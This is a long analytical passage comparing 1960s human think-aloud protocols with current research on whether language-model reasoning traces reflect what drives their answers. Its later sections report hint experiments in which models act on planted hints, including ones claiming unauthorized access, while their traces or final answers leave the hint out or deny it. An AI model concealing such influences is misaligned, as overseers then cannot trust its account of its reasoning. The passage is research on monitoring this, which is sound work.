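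Dreyfus himself explained the exceptions by saying that the student had *insight*, the psychologist Max Wertheimer's term for grasping the essential structure of a problem. On this account, the student dealt with both forms of rule 8 together because he saw that the two halves of the expression played the same role, and he went back to rule 6 because he understood what the rule did. This is a plausible reading of those two remarks, but it fits badly with the rest of the session. A student with a good grasp of the structure would have had a reason to keep rule 8, which led to the solution, but this student gave it up and followed rule 7 into the same dead end as the program. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books worried more generally that solving a hard problem *is* largely a matter of telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that a person did it by seeing what was essential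 explains little.

Dreyfus made a better case with a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote to imitate planning. They sorted the twelve logic rules into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes such as swapping the order of two letters. The program first solved a simplified problem with the essential rules, then used that solution as a plan for the original. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules before the program ran. If a student plans by working out which rules matter, the program contains the result of that work but doesn't do the work itself. Its agreement with the student therefore can't show how the student did it. The same objection applies to the General Problem Solver's table of differences and rules, which Newell, Shaw and Simon also supplied.

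### Unreported steps and the charge of circularity

The most important premise concerns the steps that nobody reported. Dreyfus called it dubious to assume that the student took these steps at all, and even more arbitrary to assume that they were of the same elementary sort as the steps the student did describe. The second objection is stronger, because even if much of problem solving never reaches awareness, as Simon and Newell had good reason to think, the unconscious part could as easily resemble the ion solution as the program.

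In his 1972 book, Dreyfus discussed a claim by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that any complete description of behavior should be able to serve as a set of instructions. He asked what instructions a person would need to pick out a red square from a display of colored shapes. One instruction could be to count a shape's sides and call it a square if there are four. To identify a side, the person could take random points and check whether they fall on a straight line. But people looking at a square are not aware of any points. The theorist can only insist that they see the points and count them unconsciously, and instructions for telling red from blue are harder still to imagine. If a psychologist assumes in advance that an explanation must be a program, they can always fill the gaps with unconscious steps, and no protocol could count against the approach.

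This is a serious problem, but investigators have ways to deal with it. Steps that a person doesn't report should still have other effects. If a student silently works through six steps on one problem and two on another, the six-step problem should usually take longer, and the student's eyes may move to the parts of the expression that those steps concern. A theory that correctly predicted such effects before anybody measured them would have support independent of the psychological assumption. Dreyfus showed that the 1961 comparison lacked this support, but not that it was impossible to get.

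Probability helps to separate what is right in the charge of circularity from what is exaggerated. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the student went through the program's steps, *R* a rival on which he took in parts of the expression at a glance, and *E* what he said and did not say. Then:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The protocol supports *H* over *R* only if the last fraction is greater than 1, which means that the student's words and silences were more likely on *H* than on *R*. Where the program trace has steps and the student is silent, *H* can account for the silence by supposing that he left the steps out. But *R* fits the silence at least as well, since on *R* there was nothing to leave out. However many there are, these silences cannot make *H* more probable relative to *R*. An investigator who counts them as agreement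 really is using the hypothesis to produce its own evidence.

The student's remark that rule 8 would lose either the Q or the P fits the program, though a person who took in the whole line at a glance might well say the same. His wrong turn with rule 7 is probably better evidence for *H*, because someone fixing one difference at a time would naturally make it, while someone with a good view of the whole could avoid it. We should discount this evidence somewhat, since the authors had studied students like him when they designed the program. But his remarks did not come from the hypothesis, and they could have contradicted it, as the one about rule 6 did.

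Dreyfus was wrong to say that there was no independent evidence for the psychological assumption, because there was a little, from one student on one problem. He also claimed that the same evidence, looked at without the assumption, tends to show that the assumption is untenable. That is also too strong, because exceptions to one early program count mainly against that program. Brey, who is generally sympathetic, gives a more moderate version of the position, in which neither psychology nor brain research had provided good evidence for the assumption or conclusively disproved it.

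### Forecasts about what computers could do

Most of the public argument was about a different question, whether digital computers could ever match human performance. Brey thinks Dreyfus's most important target was the *epistemological assumption*, the belief that all knowledge can be put into formal rules that do not depend on context. If that belief were true, a computer could reproduce intelligent behavior even if people think in some other way. Dreyfus separated the two questions himself. In his 1965 paper, after rejecting the evidence about human processes, he says that nothing so far suggests that computers could not process the same information "in their own way", and then gives separate reasons for expecting them to fail.

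Dreyfus's expectations have not held up, and neither did the ones he was attacking. In 1957 Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither happened in that time. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and that the boundary of what artificial intelligence could achieve was probably near. Papert then arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair defense of his claim about amateur chess, but not of his claim that the boundary was probably near.

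In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey argued in 2001 that this left Dreyfus's general position intact, because chess, unlike most of life, can be made to resemble a closed, formal world. He pointed out that no program could yet understand language well, answer open-ended questions about a text or interpret images. Computers now do all three. The 1965 paper included an example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who claimed that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen". Current language models do so easily. Computers have also proved open conjectures. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.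 The company reported the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Simon's forecast about psychology came closer to being right at the time. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that it had been partly fulfilled, since many influential psychologists had begun to describe the mind in terms borrowed from computers. He thought they had adopted this language without much evidence, so its popularity could not count as evidence that it was accurate.

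One part of Dreyfus's argument about method fails along with his forecasts. He had listed the field's lack of progress, along with the exceptions and the narrow range of tasks, among the things that tended to count against the psychological assumption. The field has since progressed, so that reason no longer holds. But the rest of the argument is about whether a program goes through the same steps as a person, and a machine's success at a task does not settle this. Deep Blue examined millions of positions a second, and nobody supposes that Kasparov did. A program's failure can also be evidence about how people think, and the General Problem Solver's dead end with rule 7 is better evidence about the student than Deep Blue's victory is about Kasparov.

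## What can be learned from reading a model's trace

The student's mistake with rule 7 was more informative than a correct move would have been, and mistakes are also a good place to start when reading a language model's trace. The simplest check is whether the steps lead to the answer. If they do not, the model may have reached the answer some other way or by chance.

### Right answers with invalid derivations

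Ordinary prose is hard to check automatically, so Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The program that writes each problem also records which quantities the solution needs. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 39 becomes 16. A valid trace gets 21 manatees, then 21 salivary glands, then 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and finally 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh. It doesn't use the problem's sentence about walruses, because the solution doesn't need it.

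A checking program tests whether the trace defines each quantity before using it, uses the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity. Suppose a model should add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea, but adds the number of manatees instead. The numbers of salivary glands and manatees are both 21, so the answer is still 14, but the trace is invalid.

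Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on longer problems.

| Operations | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 right answers came with invalid traces. The checker could not parse 352 of these traces. In another 377, a step used the wrong inputs, an error that a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error.

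Luck probably explains a good part of this. Multiplying by 0 gives 0, so a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Leaving aside the problems where the model got both the answer and the trace right, it answered about 30% of the rest correctly, which is better than always answering 0, but not by a huge margin.

An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model reasoned in some hidden way. The trace could be an accurate record of a bad procedure that happened to work, as when the network actually uses the manatees instead of the glands. The result undermines the inference from a right answer to sound steps, which was safe on problems like those in training but much less safe on harder ones.

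The same researchers also trained some models on traces with the words in the first part scrambled, and others on traces swapped in from unrelated problems.

| Training traces | Right at 15 operations | Right at 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 19.9% | 17.4% |
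| No trace | 24.7% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on damaged traces wrote a valid one. The model trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of problems of up to 15 operations correctly, mostly because many of them were short. A model that wrote no trace did slightly better, at 88%, so the swapped traces didn't help. But the model trained on traces with 30% of their sentences scrambled did far better at 15 operations than the model without a trace, so its traces helped even though nobody could follow them from beginning to end. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the traces were complete gibberish, because the rest of each trace was still readable.

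Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM leave out quantities the question doesn't need, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by keeping a problem's text the same and asking about a different quantity. The model then sometimes computed things that only the original question required. They conclude that short traces are not evidence of planning, since a model could have learned to work toward the end of the chain. But even in the harder version of this test, over 90% of the correctly answered problems had no unnecessary steps, so the model was mostly responding to the new question. This is a better test than reading the original traces more closely, because the two explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do on a question it has not yet answered.

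These were tiny models, and larger ones seem to do better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Of 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error, but only 2 had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. In the others, the mistake was on a path the model abandoned or later repaired, in a side remark, or in a calculation that did not affect the result. One of the two serious cases asked whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency, and the model answered "down" because the *amplitude* decreases. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason. These solutions were written for a reader, so they may be tidier than the traces the models write before answering.

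### Errors, and the readers who look for them

Long traces contain many mistakes that the final answer doesn't draw on. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 traces and step-by-step solutions into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it draws on. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no path to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one. The models often caught a mistake within a few steps, and their later remarks about a step gave some indication of whether it was correct. Steps that a model went on to approve were correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% for steps it went on to reject or doubt.

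Another language model identified the links by reading the text, and it often disagreed with human annotators about them. If it missed a link, a harmful error could look harmless. More importantly, a link in the text isn't evidence that the model that wrote the text used the earlier step to produce the later one. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs for one model with a measurement of how much hiding one step changes that model's predictions for a later step. This measurement was hardly better at finding the links than a rule that picked the nearest earlier steps.

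The word "unfaithful" can cause confusion here because *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied documents, uses it for a step that departs from the document. For example, a model may use a fact it remembers from training instead of the one on the page. In the benchmark, 49.5% of the traces with an "unfaithful" step still reached the right answer. A reader can find this kind of error, but it doesn't show whether the trace matches the network's process.

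Finding errors is also difficult. When Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' annotations with those from a debate between two language models, the annotations agreed on the first false step in only about half of the cases where both marked one. Eight other models, given the solutions without the right answers, flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average but identified the exact first false step in only 26%.

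Knowing the right answer helped these readers a lot when the solution's answer was wrong, but there was no sign that it helped when the answer was right and the reasoning contained a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the readers solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a reader had previously found the exact first error, it now accepted the solution. When these seven readers were instead told that a right answer was wrong, most of their new objections were to a step in the middle of a sound argument.

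Readers are likely to find support in a trace for a conclusion they already believe, and faults in it if they disbelieve the conclusion. Dreyfus had a similar worry about protocols. Withholding the answer from readers is an easy precaution, but Newell and Simon could not have taken an equivalent one themselves because they wrote the program.

### Steps that changed the outcome

Even a reader who finds every error may not know which steps made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this by letting the model finish the same trace many times. Let *s* be the question and everything the model has written so far, and let *a* be the next step. *V(s)* is the probability that the model will end with a particular answer if it continues from *s*. *Q(s,a)* is that probability once *a* has been added. The importance of the step is its *advantage*,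 a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer because they want to know what led the model to it.

In one trace about a geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again. Much later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The second remark led the model to a wrong sign in the point's position and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The first remark looks just as important, but it left the probability unchanged, so its advantage was 0.

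Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 completions. These estimates are noisy, so comparing two neighboring points in a trace would reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. They instead looked for longer stretches where the probability stayed roughly level, and pooled the completions within each stretch. They called a step consequential if it almost certainly moved the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps in solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The share was even smaller when the model's "thinking mode" was on and it wrote a long trace first.

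Language models that read the solutions were poor at picking out these steps. The best one scored above chance but about nine times lower than the ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues then trained models to find the steps and looked at the 0.5% that each ranked highest. When the final answer was wrong, 55–60% of these were consequential, close to the ceiling. When the answer was right, only 8–16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. Consequential steps may have been easier to find in solutions with wrong answers because the model that wrote them often seemed to invent an answer at the very end, and a reader can spot that step without understanding the rest.

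These readers were small by current standards, and the untrained ones improved with size, so a stronger model might do better. But there is reason to expect a limit, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would probably have written otherwise, which is not in the text. If the model would almost always have found the sign error a few lines later, the same remark about point A would have had an advantage near zero.

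For the same reason, a step can be necessary even if it has no advantage, meaning that it doesn't change the model's chance of success. Du and colleagues' example is a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model reliably computes each part correctly, no single step changes its chance of success, although a mistake in any step could make the answer wrong. Advantage therefore measures how surprising a step is as much as how useful it is. An experimenter has to edit a step to find out whether the answer depends on its content.

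This matters for Du and colleagues' most striking result. They counted the responses in which Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward. Thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had "effectively solved" more of the problems before it began to respond.

That seems too strong, because the probability at the first step comes from letting the model write out full solutions, so it includes all the help the model gets from writing. Someone good at long division will very probably get 4,536 ÷ 12 right without knowing before they start that the answer is 378. The result shows that thinking mode made success more predictable, and that fewer successes than one might expect came from a lucky discovery halfway through. To find out whether the network already had the answer at the start, one would have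 to examine its activations.

Measuring advantage can still reveal what a reader would miss. Du and colleagues gave the same model 100 anecdotes and asked whether each author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, because the outcome was usually settled before the model wrote anything, even though the reasoning still looked like an attempt to decide.

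No investigator could have measured any of this in 1961. Newell and Simon had one student and one session, and they could not send him back 50 times to the moment before he chose rule 7 and let him continue from there.

### Model traces beside human protocols

Protocol analysis of people has also become much cheaper. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A language model turned 4,947 transcripts into graphs of the operations each person tried. Its graphs matched those of two human coders somewhat less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other, but it finished in under two hours, for $74, while the coders would have needed about 816 hours. Waterman and Newell had hoped for roughly this kind of automated analysis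 in 1971.

Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether thinking aloud changes how people solve the problems. People who thought aloud took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for a silent group, and solved 49% of the problems instead of 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups. So thinking aloud slowed people down a little, but there was no sign that it changed their approach.

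Automation doesn't remove Dreyfus's objection. The graphs assume that people search through a series of possible moves, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't represent a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here." The researchers also had to discard more than a thousand trials because the person said nothing relevant, although those people were presumably thinking too. Within these limits, the data can still count against a theory. Only 9% of the trials contained a stated subgoal, which is evidence against the view that people work like the General Problem Solver, unless they set most of their subgoals silently.

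Researchers now also use ideas from the study of human thinking to sort model traces. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels 410,991 sentences from 15 models using a theory of the stages people go through in solving mathematics problems. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly. They collected 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from people working on 30 everyday problems, and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 then marked where each text showed any of 28 features, such as checking a step, working backward or judging one's own ability.

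Every feature in the human transcripts also appeared in the model traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common in the traces after adjusting for length. In one problem, about a friend who is slow to answer texts, a person and a model both decided that the friends had different communication styles. The person used 285 words and talked about feeling hurt, while the model used 744 and analyzed the situation from outside.

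Human and model transcripts differed most clearly when the answer was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of human transcripts averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models the gap was only 0.18. People who were failing also talked more about their own limits. Similarly, in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) counted contradictions between neighboring sentences in the output of seven models on four benchmarks, and found no significant correlation between a model's coherence by this measure and its accuracy. So a trace that reads smoothly is poor evidence that the answer is right.

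Li and colleagues suggest that human speech follows the speaker's thinking and breaks down along with it, while models produce consistent text by default. The claim about models is plausible, but the data don't establish the claim about people, which is close to what Newell and Simon had to assume. Someone who is lost may speak haltingly even if their words are a bad guide to the steps they took. Li and colleagues point out that people also leave practiced steps unsaid, which could explain part of why the human transcripts show fewer features.

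The resemblance between human and model reasoning is even weaker evidence of a shared process. Models learn to write from human text, and DeepSeek also trained R1 to sound like a person, so we would expect their traces to contain planning, doubts and corrections whether or not the network does anything similar. Because the resemblance is about as likely without a shared process as with one, it hardly favors either hypothesis.

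Differences in style are not much better evidence. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and supply the next remark. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more smoothly from what came before. Where one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 explained nearly the whole solution. Giving it more information about the problem made its remarks even less like a struggling student's. But GPT-4.1 was imitating a novice, with only a brief instruction to do so, so its fluency is weak evidence of how it would solve the problems itself.

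## Experiments that plant a cause and check whether the report mentions it

A reader cannot tell from a reasoning trace alone which influences it leaves out. The simplest way to find an omission is to plant a cause. An investigator asks the same question with and without an extra factor, such as a hint. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the factor affected at least some of them, and the investigator can check whether the traces mention it.

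This design avoids one problem with the 1961 comparison. Newell and Simon supposed the student had taken steps he didn't mention, and Dreyfus objected that their only reason for supposing this was their own theory. When an investigator plants the cause, the difference between the two sets of answers is the evidence for an unmentioned influence, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how people or models think. But the difference shows only that the factor mattered, not what steps led from it to the answer.

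### Stockings and a swinging cord

Psychologists used this design on people decades before anyone used it on language models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

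The cause of the preference is unclear. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have followed their shopping habits and held off on the first pairs they saw in case a better one came along. A person who did this would never have thought about position, so their denial would accurately describe their thoughts even though it was wrong about the cause. The preference for the right may not be general, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several later studies in which people choosing among similar items favored the middle, but that doesn't make the 52 explanations any more accurate.

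Another of their cases, a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, involves a hint in the ordinary sense. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, he wandered past and set one cord in motion. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of this, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning.

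Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the helpful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the helpful one had. This is worse than leaving out the real cause, because they also named a wrong one.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same kind of error when they planted factors that turned out to have no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging which causes are plausible, as an outsider would, and do not remember the process. On this view, a report will be accurate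 when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and probably inaccurate otherwise.

We can't infer from these results how often people are wrong about themselves in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit, though, that they were poor at predicting the effects, no better than their subjects were at reporting them.

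### Talking while working and explaining afterwards

The most detailed defense of protocols came from Simon himself, in a paper with Ericsson. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. Someone thinking aloud either speaks thoughts that are already in words or puts an image into words, and neither should change the course of the thinking much. But a person who has to give reasons, or watch for a particular kind of thought, must attend to things they would otherwise ignore, and often has to infer the answer.

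Most of the evidence against verbal reports, in their view, came from questions of this last sort. Some came too long after the event. Others asked people how they would have reacted in different circumstances, or why they had behaved differently from people in another group. People couldn't answer those from memory because they had never made such a comparison, so they fell back on general theories about causes, as Nisbett and Wilson had found.

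This explains many of the errors well, but it explains the stockings result less well. The interviewer asked at once, so delay was not the problem. If position influenced shoppers without their attending to it, they would not have mentioned it while thinking aloud either. A shopper might have said that the last pair felt a little smoother, and a transcript would have recorded that impression but not the influence of position on it.

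Ericsson and Simon accepted that protocols leave things out when a step is highly practiced, when a person recognizes the right move immediately, or when the task is so demanding that the person stops talking. They pointed out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described the solution as having more than one step also reported the hint. They also quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a protocol "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", which is very similar to what defenders of reasoning traces now say.

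There is decent evidence that talking during a task is better than talking after it. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision said more, and revealed more of the intermediate steps, than people who spoke afterwards. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card in a pile, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. This doesn't quite show that the rules produced the actions, since a person could choose a pile first and then state a rule to match.

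Talking while working might also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down. An investigator can therefore collect a protocol without much disturbing the performance, but this doesn't show that the protocol is accurate, because irrelevant chatter could also leave performance unchanged.

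A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in its timing, since the model writes it before giving the answer. But a person who stops talking can go on thinking much as before, while a model that stops writing loses the use of its intermediate results. Among the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained, for example, those that wrote no trace did far worse on long problems. On hard problems, a trace is therefore more like working on paper. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) were still defending thinking aloud against Peter Smagorinsky, who held that thinking reaches a new level of articulation when a person puts it into speech. Whether or not he was right about people, something like his view fits a model that needs its own text to continue.

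The trace may be closer to an explanation given afterwards on easy problems than on hard ones. If the network has already computed an answer when it begins to write, the trace is a justification of that answer, even though the answer appears after it on the page. Models also learn from textbooks and worked solutions, which people write to explain an answer to readers and not to record how they found it.

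### Hints for language models

Miles Turpin and colleagues brought the design to modern language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As *speak your truth* (2025) explains, in one experiment the models were shown several multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A), then a new question with a different right answer. The models became more likely to answer (A), and their reasoning did not mention the pattern. In another version, the user suggested an answer.

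In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) takes this as evidence against the simplest account of a trace, in which the question affects the trace and only the trace affects the answer. If the traces are alike but the answers differ, something other than the trace must have affected the answer. This reasoning is sound when the traces are alike, but a trace written under the influence of a hint often argues for a different answer, so the hint could have affected the answer through that argument.

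Models can also be wrong when they explicitly mention hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier work in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer showed that the hint had influenced it. This looks a lot like the shoppers' denials, though the model made its denial without being asked about the hint.

Turpin and colleagues studied models from before developers began training them to write long traces. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. One cited a Stanford professor, another hid the answer in what looked like the question's metadata, and another told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer. Some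 hints were right and some wrong. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Chen's team checked whether its trace acknowledged using the hint.

On average, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity. Traces also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

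Chen and colleagues then tried to raise the mention rate by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems. They expected a model that relied more on its trace to include more of its reasoning there. The mention rate rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. Training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward a model for mentioning a hint.

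In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of its traces. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model gets a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer is fish. It argues at length that the answer is fish and never mentions the hint.

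Both models are now old, and the questions were artificial. Chen and colleagues also point out that the tasks were not hard enough to require a written trace. A model can read "the answer is A" in metadata and use it without writing anything down, so these experiments tested traces where a model had the least need to mention the cause.

### How to calculate a mention rate

The denominator of a mention rate needs care because models sometimes change their answer for no particular reason when the wording of a question changes. If the new answer happens to be the hinted option, the hint did not influence it, and the test should not count the hint's absence from the trace as an omission.

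In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, then answers them again with a hint pointing to an option it did not choose. It switches to the hinted option on 300 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 40. Of the traces for those 300 questions, 70 mention the hint and rely on it, so the raw mention rate is 70/300, or 23%.

Since no hint pointed to the remaining two options, chance presumably explains the 40 switches to them, which is 20 for each. If chance favors no option, it also explains about 20 of the 300 switches to the hinted option. The hint itself then changed about 280 answers, and the corrected rate is 70/280, or 25%. If *S* is the number of switches to the hinted option, *O* the number of switches to other options, *k* the number of options and *M* the number of traces that mention the hint, the calculation is:

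$$\text{corrected mention rate} = \frac{M}{S - \dfrac{O}{k-2}}$$

Chen and colleagues make a correction of this kind. It works less well when the hint is correct, because a model that gets a question wrong will often get it right on a second attempt without help. Suppose 100 answers switch to a correct hint, 20 switch to the other two options, and 15 of the 100 traces mention the hint. The formula attributes 10 of the 100 switches to chance and gives a mention rate of 15/90, or 17%. If 40 of the 100 would have switched to the correct answer anyway, the hint changed only 60 answers, and the rate should be 15/60, or 25%.

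*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises this sort of concern about Anthropic's tests. In their own experiments, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, so the model was very unlikely to guess them. They used only problems that the model had failed in all 10 attempts when given no clue.

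Nisbett and Wilson dealt with the same problem in 1977. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of target words such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average, so about half of the students who gave a target word after seeing the pair would have given it anyway. To estimate how many students each pair had influenced, Nisbett and Wilson took the number who gave the target word after seeing the pair and subtracted the number who gave it without seeing the pair. They divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate, and called the result an awareness ratio.

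The ratios for eight words ranged from 0 to 244%. A ratio above 100% means that more students claimed the pair had influenced them than it actually had, so some of the claims must have been false. The hint tests have the same weakness because they estimate how many answers the hint changed, but not which ones. A trace may therefore cite the hint as a reason for an answer that would have changed without it.

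### How much the rate depends on the test

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Five types changed 10,276 answers in total. The sixth, which only moved the hinted option to position (A), changed very few and is not included in that count. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did overall, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

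Young also scored the traces by a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what a professor believes, and counted any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three other models then judged the traces that had no match. The overall acknowledgment rate by this method was 82.6%, and the two methods' rates differed by more than 30 percentage points for two of the hints.

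| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

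Almost every trace influenced by the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but only about half seemed to rely on that opinion. This is probably because a model can write down the opinion, set it aside and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A reader could therefore use these traces to identify the professor as a possible influence, but would often be misled by taking the stated reasons at face value.

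R1's mention rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader idea of acknowledgment. Young's unauthorized-access hint, for example, told the models to use the information, whereas Chen and colleagues left the choice to the model. Young does not correct for chance, but a correction would mostly raise the rates, so it would not close the gap. A mention rate evidently depends on the hint and the scoring method as well as the model, so it is risky to quote one as a measure of the model alone.

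Young also compared the traces with the models' final answers to the user. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. This fits Ericsson and Simon's distinction between talk during a task and explanations afterwards. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the figures don't establish this, because final answers are usually shorter and the models only had to choose an option. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that there was a hint.

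### Reversed questions

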